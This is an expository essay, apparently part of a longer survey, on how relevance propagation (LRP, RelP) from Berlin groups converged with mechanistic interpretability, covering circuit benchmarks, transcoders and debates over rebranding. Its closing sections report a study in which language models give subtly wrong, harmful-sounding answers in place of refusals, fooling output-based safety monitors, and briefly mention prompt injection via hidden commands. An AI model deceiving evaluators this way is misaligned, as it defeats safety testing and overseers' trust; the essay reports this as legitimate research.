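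Arora and colleagues first address what researchers had been counting as a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, an MLP layer computes 14,336 activations for each token, and a weight matrix then mixes these into the 4,096 numbers that go to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with sparse features used the mixed numbers. The activation function works on each activation separately, which favors storing meaning in single activations but not in single mixed numbers. When Arora and colleagues switched from the mixed numbers to the activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. The count of 1,500 neurons in the Pythia experiment may therefore result more from this choice than from any property of neurons.

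Their second point is about the scoring method. They used Llama 3.1 8B and the same sort of subject-verb sentences, with 300 pairs to find the circuits and 40 to test them. With Integrated Gradients, circuits made of neurons still had to be larger than circuits made of sparse features. RelP closed this gap, reaching nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 neurons, counting a neuron once for each token at which it is in the circuit. They found a similar pattern in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, where MLP activations stayed competitive with sparse features.

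Unlike the TU Berlin/BIFOLD team, Arora and colleagues hold the attention weights constant. They also give a general argument for the half rule. When the activation function is treated as a constant factor, the gated layer multiplies two weighted sums of the same input, so doubling the input quadruples the output. For such a function, multiplying the input by the gradient gives twice the output, as in the example with *a* and *b*. Halving the gradient therefore makes the scores add up to the output when the comparison value is zero. They also test RelP with a comparison value of zero, which needs no second sentence, and it again does better than Integrated Gradients.

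To find the connections in a circuit, Arora and colleagues measured how strongly one neuron drives another by running RelP backwards from the second neuron to the first. Suppose neuron A feeds neuron C both directly and through neuron B. A gets credit for both routes if the backward pass runs through the MLP layers in between, but only for the direct route if the pass stops at those layers. Stopping at them worked better. About 100,000 connections among the top 1,000 neurons reproduced over 80% of the model's behaviour, though a graph of that size is too large for a person to read.

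### A tie on the public benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests circuit-finding methods on five tasks. It measures how far a circuit's faithfulness departs from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is perfect. Its units are large, whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. For Llama 3.1:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
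|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching on connections | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated Gradients on connections | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP and ordinary attribution patching have the same average score on the benchmark, though Arora and colleagues call RelP the best method. RelP scored clearly higher only on the hard science questions, and it scored lower on two other tasks. Arora and colleagues also tried several variants of RelP and reported the best one.

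This is hard to reconcile with the large improvements in the indirect-object correlations. One possible explanation is that the benchmark needs only a rough ranking of large units, for which the ordinary gradient may be good enough. RelP's advantage would then appear in fine units such as single neurons, where Arora and colleagues found it. Their tests don't settle this, because they scored Llama 3.1 on different tasks at the two levels of detail, and for neurons they compared RelP with Integrated Gradients rather than ordinary attribution patching.

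### Steering from Dallas to another capital

Arora and colleagues also used RelP to trace how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic had traced the same problem in one of its own models in 2025, using cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers at once.

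RelP found 257 neurons that each accounted for at least 0.5% of the output. The researchers picked out 23 that had meaningful automatically generated descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match Anthropic's, although the model and the units are different.

They then multiplied the activations of each group by a fixed factor. This changed the model's answer roughly as the group's name suggests for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

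The selection of neurons makes the circuit look cleaner than it is. The researchers selected the 23 neurons whose descriptions made sense, but the other 234 also had high scores. They also picked one factor between −4 and 4 for each group, which gives an intervention several chances to change the answer.

In a more systematic test, the researchers varied the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group from zero to twice its original value across 50 questions of the same kind. In most of the questions, changing this neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This is direct causal evidence about a neuron that relevance scores had already identified, and SemanticLens and the AttnLRP demonstration lacked evidence of this kind. The experiment doesn't show how often a neuron with a high score has such a clear effect.

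### What attribution graphs hold constant

Anthropic's method draws an attribution graph for each prompt. The nodes are tokens, transcoder features and the transcoders' errors, and the connections show how much each node contributed to later ones. To make the contributions add up, the method fixes attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. Ali and colleagues had introduced the treatment of these two quantities as constants for LRP in 2022.

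| Operation | Attribution patching | RelP, TU Berlin/BIFOLD experiments | RelP, Transluce | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation divisor | Gradient | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Attention weights | Gradient | Gradient | Constant | Constant |
| MLP activation function | Gradient | Constant factor | Constant factor | Replaced by transcoder |
| Products in gated MLPs | Gradient | Halved | Halved | Replaced by transcoder |

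The experiments by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues thus share only the constant divisor with Anthropic's method, while Transluce's version shares both constants. Arora and colleagues cite both the 2022 paper by Ali and colleagues and Anthropic's as precedents for replacing non-linear steps with linear ones. The overlap alone doesn't establish that Anthropic's researchers took the idea from LRP. Anyone who wants a transformer to behave like a weighted sum on one input has to deal with attention and normalisation, and the simplest way is to hold them constant, as the Fraunhofer HHI team also did for CircuitLens.

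The two approaches differ mainly in how they handle the MLP layers. Anthropic replaces the MLP with a transcoder, whose active features respond in proportion to their input, so no further approximation is necessary. However, the transcoder is a second network that has to be trained and that introduces errors. RelP keeps the original MLP and uses LRP's rules to make it linear for one input. LRP's particular contribution is therefore to let the model's own neurons serve as the nodes of such a graph.

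### The cost of constant attention

Holding attention weights constant keeps relevance from reaching the queries and keys, as it does in heatmaps. The resulting circuit can show that information moved from "Bob" to the end of the sentence, but not which components directed attention to "Bob".

*Layer-wise Target Propagation*, from Kyungpook National University in South Korea, describes a competing method that keeps these paths. It starts from the vector that represents the answer word in the model's final layer and passes it backwards through the network. A component's score is the product of its output and this vector. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass, and no second sentence for comparison. It uses AttnLRP's rule for the softmax. With its default settings, half of the signal in an attention layer goes to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys, much as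 in AttnLRP.

The researchers ranked all attention heads and MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then removed or restored the top-ranked ones and recorded how the probability of the right answer changed. The total score below is higher when removing the top components lowers that probability more and restoring them raises it more.

| Method | Factual sentences | Indirect objects |
|---|---|---|
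| Attribution patching | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Attention heads ranked by activation | 92.8 | 92.9 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 123.5 | 86.9 |

Layer-wise target propagation was far ahead on factual sentences, but a crude ranking of attention heads by the size of their activations beat it on indirect objects. Scores can exceed 100 because the restored components, with those that work against the answer still missing, sometimes gave the right answer a higher probability than the full model does. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark would count this excess as an error, since the circuit no longer behaves like the model.

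The comparison leaves out RelP, so it doesn't show which method is better. A check against activation patching on 200 indirect-object sentences gave a correlation of 0.80 over the model's 1,024 attention heads. This is lower than RelP's correlations for attention outputs in most models, but those were measured on different models and larger units.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers varied the shares. Component scores on factual sentences were best when about 80% of the signal went to the gates, queries and keys, and 20% to the content that these control. This is evidence against treating attention weights as constant, as Transluce's RelP and attribution graphs do, at least for ranking components. For scoring input words, sending between 50% and 70% to the content worked best, so a rule that produces good heatmaps isn't necessarily the best one for circuits. The developers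 chose an even split as a compromise.

The speed advantage over activation patching is large. On long question-answering texts, layer-wise target propagation took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371.

### Neurons or transcoders

If neurons give circuits as small as sparse features do, training a transcoder needs some other justification. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who work with Anthropic, examined this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the 50 or so most active neurons for each token. They also split each neuron into two features, one for positive and one for negative activations, because the two often mean different things.

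The researchers tested each replacement by putting it into the model in place of the MLP layer. A good replacement should reproduce the layer's output and leave the model's predictions unchanged. On their own, the pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both counts, as Anthropic had reported in 2025. The researchers then trained a single linear map on top of the pruned output, which took much less training than a transcoder. With this map, the neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders did, but were still worse at reproducing the layer's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without mattering for what the model does.

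They also found that many transcoder features are copies of neurons, with encoder and decoder vectors that both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. These "neuron features" made up a small part of most dictionaries but over half of all feature activations in the late layers. In Google's Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

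Neuron features were also much more stable. The researchers trained transcoders twice from different random starting points and looked for features that appeared in both runs. With one million features, about 91% of the neuron features had a match in the second run, compared with about 1% of the others. A feature that appears in one run but not the other may reflect the transcoder more than the model. This is a serious problem for methods such as WeightLens and CircuitLens, which treat transcoder features as the model's own parts.

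Transcoders still have advantages over single neurons. They learn something that single neurons don't offer in the early layers, where neuron features are rare. They are also better at detecting narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked whether the text that most activated each one contained the phrase. Transcoder features passed this test for 75.6% of phrases. Neurons passed for almost none, except in a Gemma 4 model that has many more neurons because it contains many expert sub-networks. There, neurons passed for 20.1%.

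Polysemantic neurons also remain a problem. At their highest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their whole range they were clearly harder. This supports the suspicion that AttnLRP's candy and cold neurons may be less clean than they looked, since their topics came from their ten strongest examples. It also gives neuron-splitting methods such as PURE a new use, because a circuit of 200 neurons is only readable if each neuron's meaning in that case is known.

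Shabalin and Piotrowski built their neuron graphs with RelP. On a standard measure of how much of the output a graph explains through its features, these graphs scored lower than Google's widely used Gemma Scope transcoders at the graph sizes people normally use, but not lower than another common type of transcoder. In a larger Gemma 3 model, the neuron graphs also led to interpretable neurons for apology and distress, after a language model had filtered the candidates. By late 2026, researchers working with Anthropic were using a method that includes LRP's rules to question whether Anthropic's preferred units were necessary.

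## Shared goals or a new label

The two fields seem to have merged when researchers who work with Anthropic build their graphs with LRP's rules. A sceptic could still argue that the Berlin group has been doing much the same work since 2015 and has given it a more fashionable name.

The sceptical view that this move was a rebranding rests on three claims. First, CRP, AttnLRP and RelP all use variants of the backward pass that Bach and colleagues published in 2015. Second, the researchers changed their vocabulary only when mechanistic interpretability became prominent. Third, they still aim to serve the doctors, regulators and engineers who have to check a model's decisions.

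The other interpretation is that relevance propagation and mechanistic interpretability have converged. It assumes that the Berlin researchers now study neurons, sparse features and circuits instead of pixels, that they now test their claims by intervening inside the network, and that people outside Berlin have started to use the work for other purposes.

The age of LRP is weak evidence that the researchers only relabeled their work. Only part of the work uses it, since PRISM and WeightLens don't use relevance, and an old algorithm can answer a new question. Attribution patching runs on ordinary gradients, which are much older than LRP, and people don't usually call it a rebranding. The two readings disagree about the researchers' aims and about whether their work changed along with their terminology.

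### Samek's three waves

The group has its own account of how its research hangs together. Samek, in *Artificial intelligence*, a guest article for Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, divides explainability research into three waves. Fraunhofer HHI puts dates on them:

| Years | Aim | Berlin methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2018 | Explain individual predictions | LRP |
| 2018 to 2023 | Understand the model itself | CRP, disentangled relevant subspace analysis |
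| 2023 to the present | Understand every component systematically | SemanticLens |

Samek does not count mechanistic interpretability as one of the waves. He mentions it in one sentence, writing that the methods of the middle wave, such as activation maximisation and CRP, "form the basis of emerging mechanistic interpretability". The English matches the German original, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, which has "Grundlage", meaning basis or foundation. BIFOLD's *New Whitepaper on XAI*, about a 2025 white paper with Samek as first author, quotes him making the same claim.

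Sharkey and colleagues also divide the history of interpretability into three stages, but theirs are models that people can understand by design, such as decision trees; methods that explain why a model made a particular decision; and mechanistic interpretability. Their examples of the second stage include Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME, but not LRP. Samek names no circuits researcher. Both place their own kind of work at the most recent stage and treat the other tradition as preparation or a side branch.

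### Did CRP come first?

Samek's sentence is wrong as a historical claim about CRP. Olah and colleagues published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020, 27 months before the CRP preprint. By 2021 the circuits researchers had moved on to language models and defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering, like turning binary code back into readable source code. The CRP paper also relies on the circuits articles for evidence that single neurons have meanings. Even by Fraunhofer HHI's dates, the circuits work falls in the middle of the wave that CRP is supposed to represent, and CRP comes near its end.

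The claim is better supported for activation maximisation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that their curve detectors really detect curves. The first two are that images optimised to excite these neurons show curves, and that the dataset images that excite them most do too. Circuit analysis did build on such methods, but they didn't come from Berlin, and Samek doesn't claim they did.

He may also have meant a logical order, since nobody can explain how parts work together before finding out what the parts do. That is reasonable, and it fits the three steps of reverse engineering that Sharkey and colleagues list: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. The Berlin methods fit these steps quite well. Disentangled relevant subspace analysis and PURE split the network, CRP and PRISM describe the parts, and FADE checks the descriptions.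 But on this interpretation, CRP is one way of doing a step that the circuits researchers were already doing by other means, so "basis" is too strong a word.

Samek would have had a better case for LRP, since circuit researchers later adopted its rules, but the term "mechanistic interpretability" was originally meant to exclude methods like LRP. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, Chris Olah coined the term to set circuit analysis apart from saliency methods, the heatmaps that dominated interpretability in computer vision at the time and were drawing increasing criticism. Their list of saliency methods includes the 2015 LRP paper.

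The same list weakens another of the group's priority claims. Fraunhofer HHI calls LRP "the first method to systematically explain the decisions of neural networks", but Saphra and Wiegreffe also list a 2014 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, who made heatmaps from gradients. LRP was first only if those heatmaps don't count as systematic explanations.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Whether the Berlin work deserves the label depends on what the label means, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

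- The narrow technical sense covers research that uncovers causal mechanisms inside a network, explaining at least part of how it gets from input to output.
- The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural sense covers research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community, whatever their methods.
- The broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research, especially on language models.

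Their example of the narrow technical sense is the induction head. Given "ABABA", a language model predicts "B" with the help of attention heads that attend to the token after an earlier "A". This explanation identifies internal parts and describes how each one affects the result. A study that only varies inputs and records outputs doesn't qualify, and neither does one that only correlates a neuron's activation with certain inputs.

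Only some of the Berlin work meets this standard. RelP's circuits do, as do the pruning experiments of Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues and the band-aid experiment in the CRP paper. AttnLRP's main tests don't, because they remove words and image patches from the input. PRISM's descriptions don't either, because they record which texts go with which activations. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output. Almost nothing from Berlin would meet that stricter standard, but Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that most early mechanistic work wouldn't either. For example, induction heads explain how a model finds the "B" that completes "A B ... A", but not how it recognises that the text is a repeating pattern.

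The broad technical sense of "mechanistic" doesn't help decide between the two readings. LRP has computed a score for every hidden neuron since 2015, so one could argue that the group's work was mechanistic in this sense five years before the term existed.

In Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow cultural sense, a paper is mechanistic if its lead authors entered the field through the mechanistic interpretability community or the neighbouring AI alignment community. Nearly all the Berlin papers fall outside this definition because their lead authors came from explainable AI. Researchers inside the community have also defined it more by its culture than its methods. In a 2022 guide, Nanda avoided a strict definition and wrote that the field "feels distinct" because of its culture and what he called research taste.

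In the broad cultural sense of "mechanistic," the Berlin papers qualify automatically, as does everyone else's work. Rebranding is a concern with this usage because readers can't learn anything about the work from the label. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how researchers who had studied language models for years began to call their work mechanistic, partly to join a research community that had money and students.

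Two 2025 definitions of mechanistic interpretability differ on whether it includes starting from a human concept and looking for it in the network, a method that is very important to the Berlin researchers. Sharkey and colleagues count this as one of the field's two main approaches. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field by explanations that are causal, falsifiable and about the model itself, and uses this definition to separate it from concept-based interpretability. Searching for "watermark" with SemanticLens is therefore mechanistic by the first definition but probably not by the second. Sharkey and colleagues also require an interest in how a model solves a whole class of problems, and CRP's graph for a single photo of a bee-eater doesn't meet that requirement on its own.

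### What the papers call their own field

The group's vocabulary did change. In 2022, Achtibat and colleagues introduced CRP in the language of explainable AI. They distinguished local methods, which explain single predictions, from global ones, which show what a model has learned in general, and called their combination of the two "glocal". From PURE in April 2024 onwards, the abstracts mention mechanistic interpretability, and the SemanticLens preprint of January 2025 had "mechanistic" in its title. The timing fits the rebranding story. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, mechanistic researchers mostly published on blogs and forums until mid-2023, then became much more visible at academic conferences.

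The Berlin researchers' objects of study changed before their terminology did. The CRP paper already contained something like circuits, under the name of concept composition graphs. This suggests that the new label was not empty, since one would expect an empty label to fit nothing in the older papers.

The same word can also have different meanings. Achtibat and colleagues describe a heatmap as "a superposition of many different model-internal decision sub-processes", meaning that many contributions overlap in one picture. Three months later Elhage and colleagues published *Toy Models of Superposition*, where the word refers to features that share neurons. CRP can separate the overlapping contributions in a heatmap, but not features that share neurons.

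The group hasn't settled how the fields are related, either. PURE describes mechanistic interpretability as part of explainable AI, whereas Samek describes it as a product of that field's middle wave. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, from the TU Berlin/BIFOLD team, present two fields that emerged one after the other, and conclude that feature attribution methods "can be effectively integrated into mechanistic interpretability". Only they treat mechanistic interpretability as something other people built, and given the dates, their account is the most accurate of the three.

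### From checking a heatmap to predicting a patch

If the researchers had changed only the label, they would still be testing their methods as before, by deleting parts of the input and observing how the output changes. The record is mixed, and neither shared goals nor a new label fully explains it.

| Work | Team | Intervention inside the network | Purpose of the intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
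| CRP, 2022 | Fraunhofer HHI | Switched channels off, copied band-aid activations between images | Confirm a cue that the explanations had revealed |
| AttnLRP, 2024 | Fraunhofer HHI | Edited a few neurons on one prompt | Demonstration |
| PURE, 2024 | Fraunhofer HHI | None | |
| SemanticLens, 2025 | Fraunhofer HHI | Pruned 40 neurons | Try to repair a model |
| Attribution-guided pruning, 2025 | Fraunhofer HHI | Set weights and neurons to zero | Main result |
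| RelP, 2025 | TU Berlin/BIFOLD | Patched activations, ablated everything outside a circuit | Standard that the scores have to match |

The Fraunhofer HHI team was intervening on hidden channels in 2022, before it adopted the vocabulary of mechanistic interpretability. PURE, its first paper to use that vocabulary, had no interventions. The team's vocabulary and its use of interventions therefore didn't change together, which counts against the simple form of both readings.

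The purpose of interventions did change at TU Berlin. In the CRP study, the researchers used relevance scores to find a suspicious channel, then intervened to check whether they were right. RelP treats the result of an intervention, activation patching, as the right answer and judges relevance scores by whether they agree with it. LRP's own principles, such as conservation, therefore matter only if they improve that agreement. This is the clearest case in the Berlin work of a team accepting mechanistic interpretability's standard of proof.

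The older tests, which delete words from a text, are also interventions and show the causal effects of those words. Patching differs because it intervenes inside the model. Deleting "Alice" from a sentence can show that the model needs the name, while patching a component can show which part of the model carries it.

Mechanistic researchers didn't always meet their own standard either. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that mechanistic papers rarely mention causality any more, and that sparse autoencoders now face the old criticism of methods that find correlations in activations without showing that the model uses them. PURE's lack of interventions is a weakness, but much of the field it is presented as part of has the same weakness.

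### People and money

Saphra and Wiegreffe write that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, have given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and that students arrive already wanting to work on it. A group that wanted funding and recruits would have had good reasons to change its vocabulary.

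RelP is the best-documented link between Berlin and this community. Its first author, Farnoush Rezaei Jafari, had support from MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars). Saphra and Wiegreffe call this training programme a key entry point to interpretability for people from outside machine learning. According to the paper's acknowledgements, she completed the foundational experiments during the programme. Her co-author Neel Nanda was at Google DeepMind when he contributed to the review by Sharkey and colleagues.

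Rezaei Jafari moved in the opposite direction, bringing LRP from Berlin to MATS. She had already published an LRP method for another type of language model with Eberle and Müller. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's rule about lead authors, RelP comes only partly from the mechanistic interpretability community, although it meets the narrow technical definition better than most papers that come entirely from that community. MATS paid for only part of the work, and the acknowledgements also thank Germany's Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space, which funds BIFOLD.

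This collaboration involved shared experiments and a leading mechanistic researcher as co-author, so it is much better evidence of convergence than a change of wording, but it is a single paper from one of the two teams. The review by Sharkey and colleagues has 29 authors from companies, universities and safety organisations, none of whom lists Fraunhofer HHI, TU Berlin or BIFOLD as an affiliation. Samek belongs to the Plattform Lernende Systeme's working group on technology and data science, which connects the Fraunhofer HHI team to German industry and policy instead.

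### Who uses the Berlin work

Mechanistic researchers had returned to attribution before RelP. Saphra and Wiegreffe remark that the community gave up its original distinction from saliency methods once Nanda, Kramár and others added gradient-based attribution to its toolbox. LRP therefore looks mechanistic now partly because mechanistic interpretability moved towards it. The rebranding explanation omits this because it covers only changes in Berlin.

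The Transluce paper is the most telling case of uptake. Arora and colleagues open with the aim of overseeing AI systems and ensuring their safety, and they hope circuits will reveal reasoning steps that a model doesn't put into words. They needed a way to score neurons that was less noisy than Integrated Gradients and took less compute, and they arrived at LRP's rules. They name LRP as the source of the half rule and cite three papers by Berlin researchers for it, including AttnLRP.

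Arora and colleagues worked concurrently with the RelP team, which makes the evidence stronger in one way, because nobody in Berlin had to persuade them. They were an outside team with a safety agenda who had read the older LRP papers and found the rules useful for their own purposes. But the rules they took from Berlin, for passing a score backwards through a network, come from the heatmap research. Their method does not use CRP, which Samek considers the basis of the field.

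The Berlin researchers have also borrowed from mechanistic interpretability, sometimes taking ideas that relevance propagation already had. For CircuitLens, the Fraunhofer HHI team took the idea of constant attention weights from circuit-tracing research, not from the older LRP paper by Ali, Eberle, Müller and others, even though that paper came from practically the same group. Saphra and Wiegreffe report many complaints that mechanistic researchers reinvent older methods from language research.

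### What the work is for

The strongest part of the case for rebranding is that the aims stayed the same, at least for the Fraunhofer HHI team. In 2022 Achtibat and colleagues gave high-stakes decisions, government regulation, safety-critical applications and scientific research as reasons for CRP. Samek's later accounts give nearly the same list, with the EU AI Act as the regulation. Fraunhofer HHI describes how CRP was used to visualise the concepts of a model that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, so that researchers could compare them with the brain regions known to medicine. The 2025 white paper is about explaining AI to different audiences and uses seven invented people, from an AI specialist to an end user.

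| Aim | Samek, Fraunhofer HHI and BIFOLD | Sharkey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a decision to the person affected | Yes, for example a bank customer | Not among the listed goals |
| Meet legal transparency duties | Yes, under the EU AI Act | Treated as a question of policy |
| Correct or steer a model | Yes, for example to avoid hallucinations | Yes |
| Learn science from a model | Yes, for example new antibiotics | Yes, for example protein folding |
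| Predict behaviour in new situations | Not among the stated aims | Yes |
| Watch for dangerous reasoning | Not among the stated aims | Yes, first on the list |

The aims of the Berlin researchers and of mechanistic interpretability overlap more than their different vocabularies suggest. Samek expects methods to move from pure explanation to targeted intervention, and Sharkey and colleagues want to edit a model's mechanisms. Both hope to learn from models that outperform human experts. So even if the Berlin group's aims never changed, that doesn't mean the two fields share nothing, as the rebranding reading assumes, because they had some aims in common from the beginning.

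The word "safety" tends to hide differences between the two groups. For Fraunhofer HHI, a "safety-critical" application is one like medicine or aviation, where a model's mistake could hurt someone and explanations help an inspector find the mistake. Safety researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly worry that the model itself might deceive its developers or pursue goals they didn't intend. Unlike an inspector looking for mistakes, someone who monitors a model for deception has to allow for the possibility that its outputs are meant to mislead.

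Since 2025, members of the Fraunhofer HHI team have also worked on this second problem. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) studied how language models respond to harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse these requests, but some models instead gave answers that sounded harmful but were subtly wrong, so that following them would achieve nothing. This tendency varied unpredictably even between models of the same family, and the researchers found no clear cause for it, though more capable models were better at giving such answers.

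This trick frustrates malicious users, but it also spoils safety tests. Testers try to break a model's refusals with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its training, and often use another program to judge from the output whether the attempt worked. The dishonest answers fooled every output-based monitor that Panfilov and colleagues tried, so benchmarks counted attacks as successful that had produced nothing dangerous.

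The researchers got better results by training linear probes, simple classifiers that look for one direction in the model's activations. The probes reliably detected the dishonest answers. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe can pick up something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Panfilov and colleagues dealt with this by checking the probes on datasets where the outcome can be verified, and by using the probes' directions as steering vectors, adding them to the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

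Only three of the nine authors, Evgenii Kortukov, Lapuschkin and Samek, appear on Fraunhofer HHI's list of the explainable-AI group, and the first author is not among them. BIFOLD lists the study by Panfilov and colleagues among its own publications, dated 23 September 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. ML Anthology, a database of machine-learning papers, lists a second ICLR 2026 paper by the same three group members and partners elsewhere. *ASIDE* concerns a model architecture that separates instructions from data. Confusing the two is a security problem because a model may then obey a command hidden in a document it was supposed to summarise.

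These papers contradict the claim that the aims stayed the same. Detecting deception from a model's activations falls under the first goal on Sharkey and colleagues' list, monitoring AI systems for signs of cognition related to dangerous behaviour. The two papers are weaker evidence that the group's own methods serve that goal. The abstract on strategic dishonesty mentions neither relevance nor heatmaps, and probes were a standard tool long before the Berlin researchers used them. The group's connection to both papers is also through only one junior member and its two heads, and the first authors work elsewhere.

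At TU Berlin, by contrast, RelP is a tool that safety researchers use, but the paper describes its purpose in general terms, as helping people interpret, trust and control language models. It cites a 2025 position paper, with Eberle as first author, that calls for an "algorithmic understanding" of generative AI. That goal is closer to the scientific ambition of *Zoom In* than to monitoring for deception. A probe can detect that an answer is dishonest without locating the components that made it so, and RelP was designed for this kind of task. An experiment that combined a probe with RelP would apply the TU Berlin team's method to the Fraunhofer HHI team's question.
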